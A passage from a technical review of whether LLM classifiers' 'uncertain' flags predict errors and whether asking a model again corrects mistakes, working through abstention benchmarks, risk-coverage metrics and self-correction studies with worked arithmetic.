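Ling and colleagues used true/false questions, which are closer to classification. Their results, averaged over three models and two question sets, allow a rough version of the test, but the arithmetic below is not from their paper.

With two options, the models got about 79% of the questions right. With "Unknown" available, they flagged 34.5%, and they later got about 66% of the flagged questions right when they had to choose. The accuracy x on the remaining questions must then satisfy

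0.345 × 66% + 0.655 × x = 79%, so x ≈ 86%

When forced to answer, the models were therefore wrong on about 34% of flagged questions and 14% of the rest. Flagged questions were riskier, but abstaining on them would still give up correct answers to about two in three. By Chow's rule, abstaining on such questions is worthwhile only if an abstention is less than about a third as bad as an error.

Some of this gap comes from pooling results across models and question sets. GPT-5.4-nano made the most errors on FLD, the set of artificial logic puzzles, and also flagged the most questions there, accounting for a third of all flags. If every model had flagged questions at random within each set, at the same rates, the pooled error rates would still have been 25% for flagged questions and 18% for unflagged ones.

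The 66% figure is also a doubtful measure of forced accuracy, because it comes from repeat attempts in which the researchers encouraged the models to find an answer. A second estimate doesn't use those attempts. Adding "Unknown" lowered average accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models flagged 34.5% of the questions. If their other answers stayed the same, the lost points come from flagged questions that the models had previously answered correctly. These make up 19.8 / 34.5 = 57% of the flags, so the forced error rate on flagged questions is 43%. The same calculation can be done separately for each model and question set.

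| Model and question set | Share flagged | Estimated forced error rate, flagged | Error rate, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 42% | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 69% | 44% | 24% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 39% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 19% | 40% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 22% | 45% | 7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 15% | 43% | 6% |

By this estimate, flagged questions have a higher error rate than answered ones in all six rows, so averaging did not create the gap. The error rate among flagged questions is also surprisingly steady, at 40% to 45%, while the share of questions flagged ranges from 15% to 69%. The error rate among answered questions varies much more. A user needs a steady error rate among flagged questions to apply Chow's rule, but two sets of logic questions are limited evidence that it would hold elsewhere.

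The two estimates can't both be right. If the models got 86% of the unflagged questions right with two options, they must have improved to 91% on the same questions when "Unknown" was available. More probably, the encouragement to try again raised the 66%. Ling and colleagues had the DeBERTa model read the models' original two-option reasoning for the questions that were later flagged. Of the texts that indicated a verdict, 58.2% indicated the right one. This supports the second explanation only weakly, because DeBERTa makes many mistakes of its own.

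The choice matters for the sceptical argument because, under the paper's formula, 66% means that the models could answer about a third of the flagged questions without guessing, while 57% means that they could answer only about 15%. In one of the six combinations, however, the model got 83.4% of the flagged questions right on the repeat attempt, at most four points below its ordinary accuracy on that set. By this measure, the flag there barely separated the questions the model would get wrong from the rest. Comparing each flag with the model's answer to the same question in the two-option run would resolve the disagreement without a new experiment.

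### Risk-coverage curves

A flag divides the items once, whereas a confidence score lets the evaluator draw the line anywhere. To plot the risk-coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the n items from most to least confident and computes the error rate among the top k, for every k from 1 to n. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), as Eusebi and colleagues define it, is the average of these error rates:

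AURC = (1/n) Σₖ R(k/n), where R(k/n) = (errors among the k most confident items) / k

Suppose five posts are ranked from most to least confident, and their labels are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates over the first one, two, three, four and five posts are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average, the AURC, is about 0.20. If both errors came last, the AURC would be 0.13, the lowest possible with two errors in five posts. Ranking the posts at random gives an average AURC of 0.40, the same as the overall error rate.

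AUROC measures error detection on the same list by comparing pairs. The score correctly orders five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong label, for an AUROC of 0.83. Unlike AURC, AUROC does not improve merely because the classifier makes fewer mistakes. It also treats all misordered pairs alike. The orders "right, wrong, right, right, wrong" and "right, right, wrong, wrong, right" both have an AUROC of 0.67, but their AURCs are 0.30 and 0.25. An error near the top of the list raises AURC more because the classifier releases it at almost every level of coverage. This difference matters for a platform that automates only its most confident verdicts.

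AURC is most informative when two scores rank the same set of answers, because accuracy is then identical and only the order can differ. Eusebi and colleagues made this comparison for nine older open models on five multiple-choice tasks. One score was the label probability. The other came from a simple program, fitted on about 8,000 labelled items per task, that used the changes in the model's internal activations from layer to layer. The program had the lower AURC in 41 of 45 cases. For Qwen2.5-72B, it cut AURC from 0.256 to 0.088 on a task about document summaries, while on reading comprehension both scores already had an AURC below 0.02. A model's activations can therefore contain much information about its errors that the label probability lacks, though how much depends heavily on the task.

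A yes/no flag gives only one point on the curve besides full coverage. In the thousand-post example, that point is 80% coverage with an error rate of 12.5%. If the platform could review only 100 posts instead of 200, it would have to pick them from the flagged posts at random, and the error rate among the 900 released would be 150/900, or 16.7%. A stated confidence with only a few distinct values has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the platform can't rank items that share a value.

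This single point still has an AUROC:

AUROC = (1 + share of errors flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2

For the "Unknown" experiments, the value is about 0.64 if the models' forced accuracy on flagged questions was 66%, and about 0.73 if it was 57%. Both values are moderate, and pooling six combinations probably inflates them a little. To test whether the flag is any better than a confidence score, an evaluator should instead withhold the same number of items with the lowest confidence, then compare how many errors each method leaves among the remaining items.

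### How far a classifier is from the ideal order

A perfect score would place every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal as a benchmark. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, the best possible selective accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

In the thousand-post example a is 0.8, so a perfect flag on 200 posts would leave no errors among the other 800. Accuracy on the unflagged posts is 87.5% with the informative flag, 12.5 points short of perfect, and 80% with the random flag, 20 points short. At 90% coverage, even the perfect order reaches only 0.8 / 0.9 = 88.9%, because there are 200 errors and only 100 posts are flagged.

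Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources:

- some items have no predictable label
- the classifier may be too weak for the task
- its confidence may rank right and wrong answers badly
- a finite sample adds noise
- training may be imperfect, or the data may have changed

Only bad ranking is a fault of the confidence signal itself. If moderators split evenly over the referee post, no signal can predict whether "yes" will match the label from whichever moderator happens to review it. A large shortfall therefore doesn't prove that a model fails to detect its own errors.

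The core experiments used synthetic data and image classifiers, so the effects may differ in size for LLMs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the shortfall almost unchanged. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can reorder the items, because an item's top probability after scaling also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels, but the effect is usually small. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the shortfall most. The shortfall grew as the researchers distorted the test images more heavily, and a classifier for detecting cancer in tissue images also did worse on images from a different hospital system.

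### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of abstention, measures whether models decline questions when they should, which is slightly different from measuring forced errors. It tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 that a model should decline. Some of these have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Recall is the share of the questions a model should decline on which it abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were on those questions.

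Precision was generally high, so the researchers concentrated on recall. It ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect.

High precision means that a definite answer to most of the flagged questions would be wrong, because any definite answer to an unanswerable question is wrong. The benchmark is slightly too strict, since it counts an abstention as a mistake even when the question has an answer that the model would have got wrong. But precision also depends on how many unanswerable questions the test contains. In the experiments by Ling and colleagues, models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of unanswerable questions and 34.5% of answerable ones. At those rates, 71% of the "Unknown" responses would fall on unanswerable questions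 if they made up half the test, but only about 11% would if they made up 5% of it.

Training a model to reason at length made recall worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, the reasoning models often invented one and then solved the problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics questions and fell on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

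The reasoning texts contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers, so some information about uncertainty did not reach the output. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without significantly lowering precision. This fits both opposing views, since the wording controlled how often the models abstained, but the additional abstentions were mostly appropriate.

An LLM judge with 88% accuracy decided which responses counted as abstentions, so small differences between models mean little. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current reasoning models may behave differently, but in Demir's 2026 test on legal holdings, GPT-6 Luna still picked a holding 60% of the time when none was correct. Ling and colleagues consider AbstentionBench consistent with their own results because, in their view, training can teach a model to abstain too little on questions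 without an answer and too much on questions with one. If so, a model's overall flag rate is not very informative, because the two faults can cancel out.

### Health claims that the evidence leaves open

Fact-checking adds a complication because "uncertain" may be the correct verdict. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested systems on 1,752 biomedical and health claims. The evidence supports some claims, contradicts others and leaves 406 unaddressed. They stress that "unaddressed" describes the evidence and is not simply an "unknown" class.

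When the prompt contains only the claim, the model has to judge the medical literature from memory. It can easily confuse a claim that no study settles with one whose study it doesn't recall, and may answer "unaddressed" in either case. Doubt was often warranted, since the best LLM without retrieval or further training was right on 48.3% of the claims, slightly below the 48.6% it would have scored by always answering "supported".

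Adding documents also moved claims into and out of the "unaddressed" category. One model first gave the correct verdict, "contradicted", on a claim that a "Deep State" plot had caused a train crash involving members of Congress. It switched to "unaddressed" after receiving abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. On a claim about hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes, the abstracts helped it move correctly from "unaddressed" to "supported". A high error rate among "unaddressed" verdicts could therefore be caused by the search.

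Deka and Singh did not force the models to choose between "supported" and "contradicted". Both answers would be wrong for claims that the evidence does not address. A forced-answer test on such a task therefore needs separate options for "the evidence does not settle this" and "I cannot tell", so that the evaluator can remove only the second.

The study also used biomedical classifiers, which are smaller language models trained on labelled claims. Their error rate fell as the researchers removed the claims with the lowest confidence. For the LLMs, the researchers had not stored token probabilities, so they could measure only how often different models and prompts disagreed. They propose using low confidence and disagreement to choose claims for human review, but warn that agreement among LLMs does not make the generated evidence sound.

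### How many flagged items are enough

Many classifiers mark items "uncertain" so rarely that even a fairly large test set contains few of them. Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 posts and the classifier flags 40. If the classifier is then made to choose a label for each of those 40 and gets 14 wrong, its error rate on them is 35%, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 50% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

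If 144 of the other 960 answers are wrong, or 15%, the error rate among flagged items is 20 points higher, with an interval of about 7 to 36 points. This supports the claim that flagged items contain more errors. But if reviewing an item is worthwhile only when its chance of being wrong is above 30%, the evaluator still can't tell whether to review the flagged items, because their true error rate could be on either side of 30%. Putting the lower end of the interval above 30% would take about 81 flagged items at an observed error rate of 40%, or about 323 at 35%.

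Collecting more flags takes little effort because the classifier produces them without human labels. At a flag rate of 4%, collecting 323 flags takes about 8,100 posts, and experts need to label only the flagged posts and a random sample of the rest.

Unreliable labels are harder to deal with, because flagged items are often the ones on which people disagree. Suppose a yes/no classifier is truly wrong on 10% of both flagged and unflagged posts, but the human labels are wrong on 5% of the unflagged posts and 20% of the flagged ones. If the mistakes are independent, the measured error rates will be 14% and 26%, and flagged posts will seem to contain more classifier errors when they do not. In a fact-checking study, Deka and Singh had two biotechnology students judge 100 system outputs, deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, and the students gave the same judgement of the verdict on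 only 69. Collecting several independent labels per flagged item would show how much of the difference in measured error rates comes from the labels.

For a given classifier, a forced-answer test on recent items with reliable labels would show whether the "uncertain" flag is useful. If the interval for the difference in error rate between flagged and unflagged items lies above zero, the flagged items contain more errors. If the interval for the flagged items' error rate also lies above the cost of a review, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error, the flagged items are worth sending to people who can resolve them. If that interval lies entirely below this threshold, the platform should remove the "uncertain" option and use the forced answers, even if flagged items contain more errors. These results apply to one prompt and one source of items, so the evaluator should repeat the test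 with a reworded prompt and on later items before relying on the error rate.

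## Does asking again correct mistakes, and which items should be asked?

A platform that can't pay people to review every flagged post might send those posts back to the model instead. Flagged groups tend to contain more errors, so there is more to correct. But a second pass can also change right answers to wrong ones, and in the "Unknown" experiments, more than half of the forced answers to flagged questions were right.

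### When a second pass raises accuracy

Let A be the share of first answers that are right, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate. The second pass corrects a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones, so

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

If asking again corrects 30% of wrong answers (r = 30%) and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones (h = 5%), a classifier that is 90% accurate loses 1.5 points of accuracy, because 0.10 × 0.30 − 0.90 × 0.05 = −0.015. Although r is six times h, the classifier starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. At the same rates, a classifier that is 60% accurate gains 9 points.

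The change is zero when A equals r / (r + h), here 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. A second pass raises accuracy for classifiers below this break-even point and lowers it for those above. Further passes move accuracy closer to that point. The 90% classifier falls to 88.5%, then 87.5%, then 86.9%, while the 60% classifier rises to 69% and then 75%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived a formula for this path. If A* is the break-even accuracy and A₀ the initial accuracy, then after t passes

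Aₜ = A* − (1 − r − h)ᵗ × (A* − A₀)

Yang and colleagues estimated r and h from a single pass and used them to predict accuracy over five passes, for eight older models and eight datasets. The predictions followed the measured curves closely. When they changed the initial accuracy artificially, the final accuracy still settled at the same value. A* is an "upper bound", as they call it, only for a classifier that starts below it. The 90% classifier starts above A*, so its accuracy falls until it levels off there.

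The formula assumes that r and h stay the same from pass to pass. They could easily change, because a model that corrects its easy mistakes first leaves the harder ones for later. Yang and colleagues report that the rates stayed roughly constant in their tests, where each pass showed the model only its latest answer. The rates might not stay constant in a chat that keeps the whole history.

With yes/no labels, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so r and h are the shares of wrong and right answers that the model changes. If the model is equally likely to change right and wrong answers, r equals h and the break-even accuracy is 50%, so a second pass lowers the accuracy of any classifier that starts above 50%. With more than two labels, recovery is harder because the model can replace one wrong answer with another.

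The same arithmetic applies within a flagged group. In the "Unknown" experiments, the models got about 66% of flagged questions right when they had to choose. With r = 30% and h = 5%, a second pass on these questions would raise accuracy by 0.34 × 0.30 − 0.66 × 0.05 = 0.069, or about 7 points. The unflagged questions, at roughly 86%, are already at the break-even accuracy, so asking about them again would produce no net change in accuracy. Asking again about only the flagged third would therefore give the whole gain, about 2.4 points over all questions, with a third as many repeat queries.

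This calculation assumes that recovery and harm rates are the same in both groups, which is doubtful. A model may flag items where it is close to switching its answer, and right answers to those are probably easier to overturn. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, challenges had much larger effects on such items. If recovery stayed at 30% but the harm rate among flagged questions were above about 15%, the 7-point gain would become a loss.

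### The 2023 case against self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known challenge to the early enthusiasm for methods such as Self-Refine. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
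|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 must have given up at least about half of its right answers on CommonsenseQA in the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards another option. They tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer. The evidence is weaker for the stronger models because they were tested on only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's loss of 2.5 points on CommonsenseQA amounts to five questions.

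The paper also explains why earlier studies reported gains. Some used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. That sets the harm rate to zero and the break-even accuracy to 100%, so even guessing looks like self-correction. With this method, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. But each question has five options, so making two different random guesses among the remaining four after each wrong answer would have raised accuracy to 87.9%.

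Other gains occurred because the first prompt was poor. On a writing task with strict requirements, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after it.

A fair test also has to account for the extra responses. In one comparison on GSM8K, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while taking the majority answer from nine independent attempts gave 88.2%. A second pass should therefore do better than independent sampling with the same number of responses, but few studies check this.

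### What newer models have changed

The models in that study are now obsolete, and some newer ones do gain from a second pass. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The clearest gains were on SAT, a logic task in which the model must find true/false values that satisfy a formula. Checking a proposed set of values is much easier than finding one. The paper also tested the models on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

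The table gives results for three of the models. The recovery and harm rates follow from the published shares of answers that changed in each direction.

| Model and test | First accuracy | After revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 82.9% | 57% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, BBEH | 42.0% | 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
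| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, HLE | 16.5% | 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their errors and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy also rose on HLE, but Flash-Lite spoiled half of its right answers and Haiku more than three quarters. Their accuracy rose only because they had so few right answers to lose. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, and the second pass may have been little more than another guess. A classifier worth using is usually much more accurate than this, and similar harm rates would lower its accuracy sharply.

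Stav and colleagues also had two LLMs rate how easy it is to verify answers to each kind of BBEH question. Revision helped more on the kinds that were easier to verify (the rank correlation between ease of verification and average gain was 0.65). It tended to make no difference or make results worse on tasks such as recommending a film, where answers are hard to check and little reasoning is needed. Judging whether the referee post is a threat seems closer to those tasks than to SAT. A rule with explicit conditions, such as "names a person and describes physical harm", would at least give the model something to check.

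The researchers selected tasks on which they expected revision to work, so these results are probably more favourable than results on randomly chosen tasks would be. They also did not compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of compute.

*CorrectBench* covers a wider range of methods but has only about 100 questions per dataset. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports results averaged over several models. On CommonsenseQA, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 80.0% to 81.1%, while Reflexion without external tools lowered it to 63.9%. On GPQA, Self-Refine gained 22 points from a baseline of 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so that baseline is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the first prompt or the scoring may have been at fault. Models trained to reason at length gained little, perhaps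 because they already check their work before answering.

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods: SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns, and ReVISE, which teaches a model to decide whether to stop or refine. Training could lower the harm rate, as it did when Laban and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on artificial challenges. But Tie and colleagues found that the trained methods in their benchmark generally did worse than prompting, and they attribute this to smaller models and narrow training goals. These findings don't show how a model trained to correct itself would handle a moderation policy.

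Bilal and colleagues avoid extra training by having the model solve a mathematics problem eight times, criticize and correct each attempt over four rounds, and take the most common final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of competition problems, accuracy was 46.4% for a single attempt, 49.8% for a vote over eight, and 56.2% for the full method. Individual corrections were noisy, and the vote suppressed some of the bad ones. However, the full method generates 104 responses per problem instead of eight, and the researchers did not compare it with a vote over 104 attempts.

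### Choosing among fixed labels

Most of these tests let the model write out a solution, while a classifier has to pick from a list. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) compared the two formats in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* by giving six models the same questions in both forms and asking for up to five revisions. One set of questions was about which person or thing a pronoun refers to, and the other contained questions that invite common misconceptions.

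With free-form answers, the models changed their answers often. Many early changes were corrections, but in later rounds more of them turned right answers into wrong ones. With multiple choice, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept the right ones and most of the wrong ones. In both formats, accuracy mostly levelled off after one or two rounds. A language model graded the free-form answers, so some apparent changes may have come from how it graded new wording.

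Multiple-choice answers are not always stable when a model is asked again. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the format is stable but makes early mistakes hard to correct, yet Llama-2 lost more than a third of its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple choice. The prompts may explain the difference. Rahmani and colleagues asked the model only to review its previous responses, while Huang and colleagues' default prompt asked Llama-2 to report any serious problems.

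The most detailed evidence on yes/no decisions comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on up to three benchmarks each, for 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The benchmarks were BoolQ (3,270 yes/no questions, each about a passage), GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), and Corr2Cause (2,246 yes/no questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim).

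Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The median change on BoolQ was only about −0.6 points, but eight models lost more than a point and only two gained more than a point. The worst case, Devstral-2-123B, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so the second pass probably produced unusable answers or reversed labels almost automatically.

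Zhang reports how many answers changed in each direction for six combinations. The table shows five of them and adds the break-even accuracy calculated from the two rates.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
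| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92% | +11.2 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected a larger share of its errors on BoolQ than Olmo-3.1-32B did, but its accuracy fell while Olmo's rose, because Llama also spoiled a larger share of its correct answers. Llama corrected 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 correct ones, while Olmo corrected 96 and spoiled 40.

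The model with the largest gain in the table also has the highest harm rate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones, or 19.1%, but corrected 381 wrong answers. With the same rates and a first accuracy of 80%, it would have lost about 8 points. Its low starting point is also suspicious, because the same model solved 46% of the harder competition problems in the experiment by Bilal and colleagues. The first prompt or the answer format probably lowered its first score. If so, much of the 25.5-point gain came from a better second prompt. Huang and colleagues had found the same fault in earlier work.

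Some gains on Corr2Cause are doubtful for another reason. Three models scored exactly 84.77% on their first answers, apparently because they gave nearly every question the same label. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after revision, which is still below that score. It may have simply moved its decision threshold towards the more common label without learning anything new about the questions.

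Zhang then varied the wording of the second prompt for 11 models on BoolQ, keeping the first answers fixed. In the neutral prompt, Zhang asked the model to double-check and not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two other prompts encouraged the model to keep its answer, one more strongly than the other, and two encouraged it to switch. Asking again about every answer lowered average accuracy under all five prompts, and least under the neutral one. The stronger requests to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. Zhang gives no uncertainty intervals for the average accuracies, so the exact ranking of the prompts may not hold.

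The software that reads the answers can affect results as much as the prompt does. In one GSM8K run, Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision. In 432 cases, however, the program kept the old answer by default because the model had not explicitly said whether to keep or change it, so the unchanged total doesn't show that the model chose to leave right answers alone.

### Finding an error and correcting it

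A flag, at best, identifies answers that are likely to be wrong. In a second pass, the model must also find a better answer, and it may be good at one of these tasks but not the other. Li (2026) measured both in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions, asked the model whether each was correct, and separately asked it to check and correct the solution.

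| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% |

GPT-3.5 recognised eight times as large a share of its errors as Claude 3 Haiku did, but corrected slightly fewer. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent, which is plausible but can't be established from three averages. If they were independent, a given model would correct the errors it recognises no more often than the ones it misses, and Li does not report that comparison.

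The study also measured detection rates only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5 may have been unusually likely to call solutions wrong without being better at spotting errors. For the same reason, the study has no harm rate, so we can't tell whether a second pass would have raised any model's overall accuracy.

Li's other conclusions need similar caution. The paper argues that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction, because DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models and corrected the smallest share of its errors. But DeepSeek corrected 5 out of 30, and the 95% interval of 6% to 35% includes the other two models' rates. The paper also claims that telling the models where their errors were hurt all three. In its results, these hints lowered correction rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude but raised DeepSeek's from 5 to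 8 out of 30. The models had located the errors themselves, so many hints may have pointed to the wrong step. All three models are old, and the task is arithmetic, not classification.

*MNLI* is closer to what a classifier does. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that self-correction was almost entirely confined to neutral items. A model changed its answer on 30.3% of them, compared with 3.3% of contradictions and 0.8% of items where the second sentence followed.

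When the model checked its answers to the neutral items, it rejected 66% of the wrong ones but also 45% of the right ones. As a yes-or-no signal of error, this check has an AUROC of only about 0.60. But when the model rejected and changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing randomly between the other two labels. In this test, the model was poor at finding errors but good at correcting the ones it changed, which is the opposite of GPT-3.5's pattern in Li's study.

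The model's stated confidence helped to predict whether it would endorse its first answer, but not whether a change would be a correction. Using low confidence to trigger a second pass may therefore select answers the model is likely to change without identifying the ones it should.

### Learning which answers to revise

A program trained on labelled examples might be better than a low-confidence rule at choosing which answers to revise. Zhang tested such programs, called gates. A gate uses only the first response to decide whether to request a revision. Its inputs include label probabilities, the length of the response and whether the answer had the required format. Because it decides before the second pass, it can also avoid unnecessary revisions. A program that compares both answers and picks one might be more accurate, but it would need a revision of every answer first.

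The table shows how much the results varied. "Keep all" and "revise all" are the two policies that need no gate.

| Model and test | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
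| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7% | 40.4% | 80.5% |

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered the score by 8.5 points, while revising only those the gate selected raised it by 5.2. This is the study's best evidence that a second pass can hurt when applied to everything but help on the right items. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the gate blocked the whole gain from revision. For Llama-3.1-8B, almost all of the improvement came from revision, and the gate added only 0.6 points. Comparing the gated results only with the first answers would have credited the gate with 26 points.

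Across the panel, gates that used all the inputs beat both simple policies in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. The median gain over keeping every answer was at most half a point on any test, so Qwen2.5-7B was an exception.

Zhang also tried cut-offs based on confidence alone, which are closest to using a flag. On BoolQ they beat both simple policies in 10 of 17 cases, with a median gain of 0.4 points over keeping every answer. On Corr2Cause they beat both in only 1 of 15. Cut-offs based on the format of the first answer had larger median gains than confidence on both GSM8K and Corr2Cause, but some of the "corrections" on those two datasets probably repaired answers that the program could not read. Zhang warns that these comparisons cover different sets of models and are not controlled experiments.

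The study also describes all the gate results as exploratory. For many of them, the surviving records do not show whether the examples used to choose a gate were separate from those used to test it. If they overlapped, the gates will look better than they are. The gates need labelled data, and BoolQ comes with 9,427 labelled training questions, far more than a platform is likely to have for a new rule. The study included no commercial frontier models.

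A confidence threshold can also work within a single response. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that asks a model to reconsider a reasoning step only when confidence in that step falls below 0.5. The prompt does not tell the model that the step is wrong. Results improved overall but varied between tasks. This supports selective revision for reasoning, although a classifier that returns only a label has no reasoning steps to revise.

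### Keep all, revise all or revise the flagged items

Asking again about only the flagged items improves accuracy if the accuracy of the flagged answers is below their break-even point, using r and h measured within the flagged group. This works better than asking again about every item only if the accuracy of the unflagged answers is also above the break-even point for their group. A high error rate among flagged items makes the first condition easier to meet but doesn't guarantee either.

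The thousand-post example shows how the same flag can succeed or fail. The model's forced answers are wrong on 100 of the 200 flagged posts and on 100 of the other 800. In the first scenario, recovery is 30% and harm is 5% for flagged and unflagged posts alike. In the second, the flagged posts are close calls, and the model switches between right and wrong answers in both directions, with 20% recovery and 25% harm. The unflagged errors are careless mistakes, such as overlooking the words "against a person" in the rule. The model corrects 35% of these errors and changes 1% of its right answers on unflagged posts to wrong ones.

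| Policy | Right answers, same rates everywhere | Right answers, flag marks close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 800 | 800 |
| Revise all | 820 | 823 |
| Revise the 200 flagged posts | 825 | 795 |
| Revise 200 random posts (average) | 804 | 805 |

The flag separates right from wrong answers equally well in both columns, but revising only the flagged posts is the best policy in the first column and the worst in the second. In the second case, the platform should revise every post, or even only the unflagged ones.

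An evaluator who has already run the forced-answer test only has to add a second pass over all the forced answers, including those to unflagged items. The evaluator can then calculate each policy's accuracy from the records of both passes. If the flag depends on a confidence threshold, the evaluator must choose that threshold using other items, or the comparison will have the weakness that Zhang identified in the gates.

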